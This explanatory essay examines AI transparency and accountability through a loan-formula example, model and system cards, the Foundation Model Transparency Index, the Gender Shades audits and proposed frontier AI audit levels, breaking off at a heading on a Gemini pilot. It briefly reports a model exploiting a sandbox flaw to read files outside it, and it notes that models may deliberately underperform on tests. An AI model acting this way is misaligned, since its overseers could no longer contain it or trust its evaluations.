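# Transparency and accountability across the AI lifecycle: trust, debugging, outside audits and explanations to users

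## What is disclosed, to whom, and at which stage

Transparency in artificial intelligence means making an AI system, and the conduct of the organisation behind it, open to inspection. A company can do this by publishing facts about a system for anyone to read, keeping records that its own engineers can search after a failure, letting outside evaluators examine the system under agreed terms, or telling a person why the system produced a particular answer.

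People who demand transparency usually hope that someone will have to answer for what an AI system does, and that people will know when to rely on it. Whether disclosure achieves either depends on what the company discloses, to whom, and at what stage of the system's life.

### A loan formula

A lender decides on small loans with this rule:

score = 0.5 × income in thousands + 2 × years without a missed payment − 3 × open store cards

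The lender approves anyone who scores 20 or more. One applicant earns 40 thousand a year, hasn't missed a payment in three years and holds three store cards (credit cards issued by shops). Her income gives her 20 points, her payment record adds 6 and her store cards subtract 9, so she scores 17 and the lender refuses her.

Actual credit models have more inputs than the loan formula, and nobody can yet reliably explain why a large language model produced one output and not another. But the loan formula fits on one line, so any transparency problem that remains with it cannot be caused by the model's size or obscurity.

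### The records a system can leave

An AI system's lifecycle runs from design through data collection, training, testing, release, monitoring and updating to retirement. The OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* follows much the same sequence and says each participant should be accountable for the system according to their role, context and ability to act. In the Australian Government's *AI system lifecycle*, part of a standard for public agencies, a team can return to earlier stages to revise its data or design if a problem appears after deployment. One reason to document decisions is that the people who revisit them may not be those who made them.

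The design stage produces statements of purpose. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, those that could seriously affect people's safety or rights, to draw up technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, this includes the key design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, and the trade-offs its makers accepted. For the lender, this would be a memo explaining why the bar is set at 20, since the formula alone cannot show whether that number is meant to keep defaults down or to ration limited funds.

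At the data collection stage, a developer can disclose the data's provenance: where the data came from, how the developer obtained and selected them, who labelled them and how they were cleaned. Suppose the lender fitted its weights to old loan files in which many incomes were missing, and an analyst filled the gaps with averages. The weight of 0.5 on income would then depend partly on guesses, and nobody could tell this from the finished formula.

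Training leaves behind settings, code, a record of the computing resources used and often several intermediate versions of the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company takes "snapshots" of a model at various points in training, and its test results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. Without that note, readers could not tell which snapshot the results came from. Test results are the record of the testing stage, for which Annex IV requires test logs, the metrics used to measure accuracy and potentially discriminatory impacts, and reports dated and signed by the responsible people.

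Once a system is running, it can log its own activity. *Article 12* of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The logs are meant to provide traceability, the ability to follow an output back to the inputs, model version, data and decisions that produced it. If the refused applicant from the earlier example closed her third store card last month but the credit bureau's file still counts it, her correct score is 20 and the lender should have approved her. Someone could find the mistake in minutes from a log entry with her three inputs, the time and the version of the formula, but not from one that recorded only "refused".

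*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, lists what such logs typically hold: inputs, outputs, timestamps, calls to other software, model versions and errors. It argues that many serious failures arise from how people delegate to the system and oversee it, which these records don't show. The lender's log would look the same whether a loan officer with the power to overrule the 17 reviewed it carefully or clicked past it unread.

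Updates should come with a change log. If the lender cut the penalty per store card from 3 points to 2, the same applicant, with the same three cards, would score 20. Someone refused in March and approved in April might reasonably want to know that the rule had changed and her circumstances had not. Published change logs for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, often list only corrections to the documents about them. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. Six days later, it clarified which alignment tests it had constructed after training and added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within two days because some figures carried the wrong model's name. Such corrections help readers of the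 documents but do not show whether the models have changed since.

An incident report describes a failure or a near miss. In the September card, Anthropic reported that an outside testing partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, to read files outside it. The company rated the incident low severity. The last stage is retirement, when an organization decides what to keep. A lender that deletes the old formula and its logs can no longer reconstruct how anyone scored 17.

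Developers can keep all of these records, but many do not. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an industry in which developers work on several projects at once and regard documentation as slow and optional, so auditors later find gaps in the records of training data, labelling and quality checks.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Datasets and trained models can be released with documents that describe them. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed an idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of its operating characteristics and test results. Its datasheet is a set of questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its creators collected and processed it, and what others should or should not use it for. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed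 a companion document for trained models. A model card describes the model's intended uses, limits and performance in one to two pages, with the results broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type.

System cards describe the whole product, not just the model inside it. An early one came with Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) and covered how Instagram ranks posts in its feed. Meta reasoned that one product can use an image classifier to remove harmful content while another uses the same classifier to recommend posts, so a card about the classifier leaves out most of what matters to users.

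Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet does not replace tracking data provenance or versions, and does not prove what a dataset contains. It records the creators' account of their work, which may be its main value. The data-management text *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the datasheet as the place to explain choices such as those filled-in incomes, so that the next user does not have to infer them from a map of the data's processing. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a developer might be unable to describe its training data, and in that case ask for a minimum, such as how groups are distributed in the data.

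Frontier developers have since greatly expanded the format. Anthropic's September card is more than 200 pages long. Most of those pages cover tests of dangerous capabilities, resistance to misuse, and honesty under pressure. Less than a page covers the training data, which it describes as a proprietary mix of public web material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the card because they are the same model with different safeguards. A document about the model alone would leave out that difference.

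The formats are popular but not uniform. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) counts more than 2,000 citations for each of the two founding papers, but also cites studies that found the resulting documents inconsistent and incomplete. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the original model card has no dedicated place for safety evaluations because it was designed before general-purpose models existed. Each company that publishes safety tests therefore has to decide how to lay them out, which makes cards harder to compare.

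### Four audiences

A document that gives engineers what they need can be useless to everyone else. In *Transparency in Generative AI Systems*, Smith and Luka (2026) draw a comparison with a building, where occupants need exit signs, operators need blueprints and inspectors need compliance reports. For AI systems, it helps to distinguish between developers, outside evaluators, the general public and affected users, meaning the people who use a system or are affected by its decisions.

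The lender's developers want anything that helps them find faults, including raw logs and old versions of the code. Outside evaluators want to check the lender's claims for themselves. An external audit is an assessment by an independent party against stated claims or standards. For the loan formula, it might mean running thousands of past applications through the formula and comparing refusals across age groups. The auditors would therefore need the applications as well as the formula. Because the applications contain private financial details, they call for confidential access, in which chosen outsiders see non-public material under agreed terms. Lenders can also audit themselves, but Verma and colleagues note that the results of internal audits rarely reach anyone outside.

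Public transparency, meaning information that anyone can read, serves journalists, voters, competitors and would-be customers. They mostly want to know what the system is for, how often it goes wrong and who checks it. Some researchers now score AI companies on how much of this they publish. The refused applicant's questions are narrower. She wants to know why she got 17, whether the three cards on file are correct, and what would change the answer (closing one card would). She can't learn this from an error rate across 10,000 loans, nor can the public work out that rate from her file.

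Mitchell and colleagues hoped that one card could reach all these readers, including people affected by a model who might use the card to seek a remedy. The evidence so far is discouraging. In a survey of 400 end users, developers and policymakers reported by Smith and Luka, only 32% of the end users had ever opened a model card. End users gave priority to citations, privacy information and signs of the system's confidence, while developers and policymakers gave more weight to training data, independent audits and effects on society. Google funded the playbook that contains these figures, and the sample is small for three groups worldwide, but the difference in priorities is roughly what one would expect from the loan example.

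### Accountability and trust

If the lender publishes its formula on its website, anyone can see that having a store card takes three points off a score, but nobody can make the lender explain why. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences can be a fine or a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and leaves parliament to act on it.

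Scholars have disputed whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, since reporting, justifying and debating may be enough. Bovens includes them because, he argues, the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never used, separates being held to account from merely providing information. On this view, transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because it need not involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. Bovens was writing about public authorities in the European Union, which had parliaments and courts to answer to. A private AI company may have no comparable forum for a given decision unless a law or contract creates one.

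The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry separates trust, an attitude that one party holds towards another, from trustworthiness, a property of the party being trusted. People can trust someone who is untrustworthy or distrust someone who is trustworthy. Many philosophers also distinguish trust from mere reliance, since someone who relies on an alarm clock may be disappointed when it breaks but is not betrayed. By that standard, the applicant may rely on the formula, but she trusts or distrusts the lender.

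Computer scientists tend to accept that people can trust the system itself. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines this trust in terms of a "contract", some specific thing the model should do. A person trusts the model to keep the contract when she believes it can and accepts the risk that it will not. Her trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. The paper proposes a test that works at least in theory, which is to change the model's ability to keep the contract and see whether the trust changes. If a loan officer accepts every score because the software looks professional, he would carry on as before if a random number generator replaced the formula, so his trust is unwarranted even while the formula works. A colleague who compares scores with actual defaults each quarter would notice the change. Warranted trust is therefore a better goal for transparency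 than more trust, since it rises and falls with the reliability of the system or company and sometimes means distrust.

### Where the views divide

There are five competing positions on disclosure. Advocates of public disclosure want the important facts published so that anyone can use them. Others would put independent auditors first and give them confidential access to material that no company will publish. A third group defends withholding some details because they help attackers, expose private data or reveal trade secrets. Critics of disclosure argue that information changes little unless a body with power acts on it. The fifth position is that people are owed reasons for decisions about them, such as the refusal of an application, whatever the public or the auditors may learn.

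These positions differ partly over values and partly over questions that evidence can help settle. Does being able to see inside a system help its developers find and fix faults? How much must outside evaluators see, and who decides what they may publish? When a model outputs an explanation for its answer, does the explanation match how it produced the answer? Do explanations help users trust a system as much as its reliability warrants, or do they only increase trust? And when a law requires disclosure, is anyone held accountable for what is disclosed?

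## The case for disclosure to the public

Advocates of public disclosure start from the premise that outsiders cannot sensibly compare, criticise or choose among systems they know nothing about. Suppose the applicant who scored 17 wants to try another lender after her refusal, and she knows the four in town only from their advertising. She can't tell which of them penalise store cards, or which refuse the most people who would have repaid. A newspaper that wanted to criticise the worst of them couldn't identify it either.

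*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls transparency about AI companies "an essential public good" and argues that corporate governance, competition and the prevention of harm all need it. Public disclosure is appealing partly because it costs no more to inform many people than one. Anyone can read a lender's published error rate for free, whereas an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement may be able to tell the public very little.

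Publication also brings in different kinds of readers, who notice different problems. Suppose the lender publishes its formula. Its own analysts have already studied it many times, looking for better ways to predict default. Someone who has just moved to the country would notice that, because she has no credit history, she gets zero points for years without a missed payment, the same as a person who missed one last week. A debt adviser might work out that a man who earns 58 thousand and holds three store cards scores 20 and gets the loan, even if he missed a payment yesterday (29 points for income, none for his record, minus 9 for the cards). Neither reader needs statistics to see the problem, because they have their own reasons for looking. Outsiders already do something similar with frontier models. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns the published cards of 28 models from nine developers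 into trading cards, so that anyone can compare the models and look for gaps in what the companies report.

Advocates also expect publicity to give companies a reason to improve. When Stanford researchers first ranked AI companies on transparency in 2023, Rishi Bommasani, one of the project's leaders, hoped that seeing how they compared with competitors would motivate them, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) expected journalists, investors and customers to add to the pressure. They also thought a public ranking would help employees who already wanted more openness by giving them a concrete target to point to. Public promises can work in a similar way. Google had promised to publish safety documents for its models, and British lawmakers took up the matter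 when those for Gemini 2.5 came late, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

### Three face classifiers, before and after

The best evidence that publicity gets faults fixed comes from face-analysis software. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that labelled faces in photographs as male or female. The companies' documentation gave no results on the standard tests for this task.

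Those tests would not have revealed much anyway, because about 80% and 86% of the people in two widely used sets of faces had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose parliaments with many women, in countries where most people's skin is either much darker or much lighter than average. A dermatologist assigned each face a skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers grouped the three lightest types as lighter and the three darkest as darker.

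In the spring of 2017, Microsoft's service got 6.3% of the faces wrong, Face++ 10.0% and IBM 12.1%. For lighter-skinned men, no service had an error rate above 0.8%. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM.

Microsoft's result shows how an average can hide this. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the portraits, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%. Weighting each group's error rate by its share gives the overall figure:

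0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0 ≈ 6.3

Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government face dataset. With that mix, the same four error rates would average about 2.2%. A company could publish that number in good faith and never learn that its product misclassified one in five darker-skinned women.

Microsoft's errors on the South African portraits were all on darker-skinned women. These portraits were sharp, with consistent lighting and poses, and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people, so lower photo quality in the African portraits does not seem to explain the errors.

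Buolamwini and Gebru sent the paper to the three companies in December 2017, before publication, and named them publicly in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. It used the same portraits, which the companies had never received, and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each company's error rates on its worst and best groups.

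| Company | In the first audit? | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 points depending on the company, though they remained higher than for any other group. The companies' overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

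The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks. Nobody had tested either company in 2017, so they might have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The 2018 results show only that both were about where the other three had been a year earlier. The companies also weren't chosen at random, and Kairos had publicly responded to the first audit. There is better evidence that the audit prompted improvements at IBM and Microsoft, because both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. IBM had new results ready for the public launch, so the prospect of publicity seems to have been enough to prompt its update.

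The repairs were also narrow, because guessing someone's sex from a photograph is a different task from checking whether two photographs show the same person. When the US standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms on the second task, it found false matches 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. IBM tried to gather more varied faces, but its dataset used Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to be included.

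Publishing the audit let other people use its results. Amazon shareholders cited it when they asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies.

*Gender Shades* is good evidence that publicity works, but weaker evidence for disclosure by companies. The three companies volunteered no information, so the researchers used services that were open to any software developer and published what they found.

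### How the transparency index works

Querying a language model will not reveal what its training cost or what its data labellers earned. Only the company can supply such facts. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how many of them companies publish. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other products can run.)

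The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about a company and its flagship model. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into the model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release; and 36 cover its use and effects. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it has published enough detail. It would get no point for listing only "text generation" as a capability, because the 2025 indicator requires the specific capabilities it trained the model for. All points count equally, so publishing a figure for water use counts as much as publishing a full set of risk tests.

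Two researchers score every answer separately. In 2025 they made 1,300 scoring decisions across 13 companies. The pairs agreed on 89.4% of these and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then saw its provisional scores with the reasons and had a week to send a first response. Many then exchanged emails and held calls with the team. On average, companies clarified or corrected 18.9 answers, and their final scores were 9.7 points higher than the provisional ones.

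The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, relied on what the researchers could find online, and the ten companies it scored averaged 37 out of 100. For the May 2024 edition, the team kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports. Fourteen developers did, and they averaged 58. Some of that rise probably came from information that the first search had missed, but Bommasani and colleagues also found that developers had released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

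New disclosure is the clearest effect the index has had, because the information came out in reports that the index team had requested. Some of it was minor, such as several companies' clarification that they used no human labour to create training data. A more useful example, from the 2025 edition, concerns how companies protect their models from theft. An earlier study of 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to provide this protection, found that 11 had published nothing about how they did so. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index now describe their measures, some of them for the first time because the index team asked.

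### Who publishes what

The 13 companies scored in December 2025 averaged 40.69. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, got 72, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs got 66. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all scored between 26 and 46. Mistral scored 18, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Companies are most open about their policies and release plans. They earned 75% of the available points for explaining how they and their customers can guard against misuse, and 69% each for information about releases and for acceptable-use policies. They scored lowest on the properties of the training data, at 15%, followed by usage data at 25%, computing power at 26% and the model's impact at 29%. Ten of the 13 companies published none of the requested figures on energy, carbon or water.

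Twelve companies published results on what their models could do, but only four released results on the models' risks at launch. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from questions the model was trained on.

In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) quotes the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, as favouring openness, and says they could start at once by publishing how much computing power they used to train each model. In the 2025 index, only IBM and Writer had published this figure for their final training runs.

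Four companies in the sample sell mainly to other businesses. Three of them got the three highest scores, but the fourth, Amazon, scored only 39. Wan and colleagues suggest that a firm building a product on someone else's model takes on that model's risks, so it asks about training data and test results before it buys. A person using a chatbot at home has little use for most of this information. If that is right, customers do reward disclosure, but mainly business customers.

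### How far transparency really fell

The average score dropped by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, mostly because the list of companies changed. Two of the three top scorers in 2024, the German company Aleph Alpha and the group behind the coding model StarCoder, were not on the 2025 list, and the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged under 22. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by six points, from about 55 to about 49.

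The indicators had also changed. Of the 100 used in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were revised and only nine were unchanged. The team had deliberately made several indicators harder. With so few in common, there is no reliable way to tell how much of the six points comes from the harder test.

Still, method doesn't explain the whole decline. IBM gained 31 points on the harder questions and Writer gained 16, while the other seven companies lost an average of almost 15 points, with the largest falls at Mistral (37), Meta (29) and OpenAI (14). Wan and colleagues also found companies withholding information they used to publish. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but didn't name one in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data, and Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Part of Mistral's fall, however, reflects its change of flagship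 from a model anyone could download to a closed one.

Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. The researchers wrote the reports for six companies themselves, and those scored about half as high as the reports that companies wrote. A company that declines to take part can therefore lose points without withdrawing any information, and this may have hurt Anthropic and Mistral, which had both written their own reports the year before. Several large developers did become less open, but by much less than the drop in the average score implies.

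### What companies report after release

Usage and impact are among the index's weakest topics, and Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by large technology companies, covers only those in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). Its researchers reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to assess how well 13 organisations share information on how people use their models, support research into the effects on society, report incidents and policy breaches, and publish user feedback. They rated progress on each practice as limited, moderate or significant, rather than giving a score out of 100, with one rating for the leaders and another for the rest.

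The leaders had made significant progress on usage information. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic, for example, had published an analysis of one million consumer conversations. The leaders' progress on reporting incidents was only moderate, and other companies' was limited. Companies report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate, but the public still doesn't know how common other kinds of misuse are. Companies also report some security incidents but often overlook wider harms to users.

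Partnership on AI worries that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly have companies report in private. It argues that private reports cannot create the trust and accountability that public ones can. A regulator may well learn more from a confidential incident report than a newspaper would from a public one, but the confidential report doesn't help a business decide which model to buy, or help a researcher find out whether an incident at one company has also happened at another.

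### When published statements are false

One objection to this scoring is that it measures what companies say, not whether it is true. IBM earned a point for estimating that one of its Granite models cost $10 million to build, including $4 million for processing data. It would have earned the same point if the real cost were $15 million. A company can sometimes earn a point by saying that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

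Advocates can reply that a company is easier to catch if it makes a false public statement than if it says nothing. For example, after *Gender Shades*, IBM ran its own version of the test and published an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. They traced the difference to IBM's decision to count only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. The two figures could differ without anyone lying, but no one could have found the reason if IBM had not published its figure.

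That reply works only if outsiders can run the test themselves. The refused applicant can use the loan formula to check her 17 by hand, but if the lender announces that 97% of its borrowers repay, she has to trust the figure. Readers have to take most of what AI companies publish on trust too. Only IBM and AI21 Labs released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat their capability tests. Only IBM did so for risk tests, and no company did for tests of its safeguards.

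Low scores are therefore easier to trust than high ones. Anyone can confirm that a company has published nothing about its training data, but confirming that IBM deserves its 95 would require records that IBM has not published.

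## The case for confidential access by independent auditors

IBM could show that it deserves its score of 95, without publishing anything more, by letting an outsider whom readers trust inspect its records. Supporters of confidential access want independent auditors to inspect records this way across the industry and publish their conclusions.

A lender that claims 97% of its borrowers repay could keep its loan files private but let an auditor count the repayments and report whether the figure is right.

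In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that public transparency alone cannot make people's trust in the most capable AI systems match those systems' reliability. Some safety-relevant details are rightly confidential because attackers could use them to get around a model's safeguards, and others mean little to non-experts. Outsiders also have good reason to doubt companies that check their own work. Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Of the Boeing employees assigned to represent the regulator, 39% reported undue pressure from management.

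Brundage and colleagues expect public information to become less adequate over time. Companies may keep some dangerous models for internal use, where no customer can test them, and a capable model may deliberately do badly on a test. They therefore want auditors to be given deep access to non-public information so they can verify companies' safety and security claims and compare companies' practices with relevant standards.

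Some of the paper's authors would benefit if companies took this advice. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, a think tank that promotes such audits and plans to pilot them, as he explains in *The Launch of AVERI*. Several co-authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which would get more work.

### The comparison with financial audit

Investors read a company's published accounts but not its contracts or bank records. An auditor reads those documents and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that AI auditors will act like accounting firms. Brundage and colleagues develop the comparison, likening a system card to the accounts, and safety and security measures to internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and theft. An AI auditor would check that the card is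 true and that the safeguards work.

Financial audit shows that companies will let outsiders examine their secrets if investors or the law require it, but it also shows how auditors fail. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Losing Enron over a harsh audit would have cost Andersen more than twice its audit fee. Because Andersen was also a consultant to Enron, it could end up auditing work it had helped design.

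After Enron collapsed, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. The board's inspectors have repeatedly complained of box-ticking that could miss larger problems. Auditors promise only "reasonable assurance" and have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, but many people think a clean audit means there is no fraud, a mismatch the profession calls an expectations gap.

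AI auditors would have a harder job than financial auditors for at least two reasons. Nobody has yet agreed on criteria for frontier AI that are as detailed as accounting standards. A company can also change its model the week after an audit, whereas annual accounts cover a year that has already ended.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make clear how much assurance an audit can provide. The levels differ partly in how much access the auditor has. With black-box access, an auditor sees only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access also reveals its internal workings, and grey-box access reveals some of them.

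| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can detect | Feasibility, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, mostly through black-box access, and a few internal documents, usually for a few weeks | Most of what the company says | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Possible now |
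| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems for months; samples of logs and training data; safety documents; staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice | Expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models for several years; any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
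| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, inspections of hardware and unannounced visits | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or break the cryptography | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

An AAL-1 auditor of the lender might submit a few hundred invented applications through its website. An application with the refused applicant's details would score 17, as the formula predicts. The auditor would have to trust the lender's claim that it scores real customers with the same formula.

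At AAL-2, the auditor would recalculate the scores in a sample of real files and ask loan officers how often they overrule the formula. This could reveal that the lender took its 97% from its best quarter, but not that it keeps a second set of files elsewhere. An AAL-3 auditor would have access to every file for years and could watch each change to the formula as it happened. An AAL-4 auditor would assume that the lender is trying to cheat, so would require logs that the lender can't secretly alter, arrive without notice and offer rewards to staff who report hidden files.

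A level describes the auditor's confidence in the findings rather than the company's safety, so an auditor could be highly confident after an AAL-3 audit that a company's safeguards are poor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk from its models among the first AAL-1 audits. They roughly estimate that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. At the time of writing, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, so the dates in the table are largely aspirational. The scheme also assumes that more access makes an audit better, which experiments can test.

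### Why auditors would examine the whole company

An auditor who assesses a model correctly can still draw the wrong conclusion about the company that runs it. For example, the auditor might confirm that the loan formula on a lender's website works as described, while the lender's phone app still uses an older formula. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error.

Auditors who test only a company's public product can miss risks in its other systems. A developer may run research models, previews for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions, and the public product may behave better than any of them. The same model can also become riskier if the company relaxes a filter or lets it use a new tool. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may help with the same task when other software splits it into harmless-looking steps.

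Good safeguards on the public product do little if the company stores the model carelessly, since a thief could run a stolen copy without them. At least two frontier companies have already had AI research secrets stolen.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. If a company can't account for some of its computing power, it may have trained a model that the auditor has never seen. Auditors can also interview staff to find out whether they follow the written release policy when a deadline approaches. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture.

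### Findings with an expiry condition

Suppose an auditor measures the lender's refusal rates in March, and in April the lender cuts the penalty for store cards. The March rates no longer describe the lender's decisions, so anyone who still relies on the report will be misled, even though the auditor made no mistake.

Brundage and colleagues want each certification to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the model. If one of these changes materially, the certification should lapse or carry a warning until the auditor has reviewed the change. They suggest reviewing governance once or twice a year, reviewing new models and serious incidents as they occur, and using automated monitoring for settings that can change at any moment.

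Nobody has yet agreed on how much a system must change to trigger a new review. If the threshold is too low, auditors will spend their time on trivial updates, and if it is too high, certificates will remain valid after they no longer describe the system. Expiry conditions also can't fix a test that was already out of date when auditors used it. As Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

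### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Giving outsiders deeper access creates new opportunities for leaks and theft. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, recommend combining technical protections with physical ones, such as working on the company's premises, and legal ones, such as confidentiality agreements. Auditors could also run any analysis they like on a model without receiving a copy of it.

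Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. If a company sees the questions, they may end up in its training data and inflate later models' scores. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. An evaluator who tests a model through the company's usual interface has to send the company the questions. The alternative is for the company to hand over the model's weights, the learned numbers that correspond to the 0.5, 2 and 3 in the loan formula, but anyone who has the weights can copy the model.

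Trask and colleagues propose a "double-blind" evaluation, in which neither side sees the other's secrets. Suppose a consumer group has invented 1,000 loan applicants to test a lender for age discrimination, and the lender wants to keep its formula secret. They could load the applicants and the formula into a sealed computer that reports only the refusal rate for each age group.

The sealed computer is a secure enclave, a protected environment that even the machine's owner can't look into. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

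Both sides also need to know what software is running inside. As each layer of software loads, the system computes that layer's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the layer changes. The chip signs these fingerprints with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it. The signature shows that the fingerprints came from a genuine chip and that nobody has altered them.

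A fingerprint alone doesn't reveal what the software does. With reproducible builds, the developers publish the source code and ensure that anyone who builds the program from it gets the same file, and therefore the same fingerprint. The consumer group, or someone it trusts, can then read the code, build it and compare the resulting fingerprint with the one in the chip's report.

Finally, each side can redact parts of its own code if the enclave verifies that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, or allowlist, none of which can send data out. For example, the lender could hide that it multiplies income by 0.5, and the consumer group could still confirm that the hidden lines only do arithmetic.

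The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its model and code, and the evaluator prepares its questions and scoring code.
2. One side starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
3. Both sides request the signed measurement and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they can exchange mock versions to practise with.
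5. Both sides upload their real material, with any redactions.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, including the confirmation that the redacted parts follow the allowlist, and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they agreed should have it.

In the basic design, the evaluator receives only aggregate results, such as a refusal rate across hundreds of people, which reveal much less about the loan formula than individual scores would. If the consumer group could see individual scores, it could invent an applicant with an income of 10 thousand, no payment record and no store cards. The applicant would score 5, which reveals that income has a weight of 0.5, and two more invented applicants would reveal the rest of the formula.

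### The Gemini pilot

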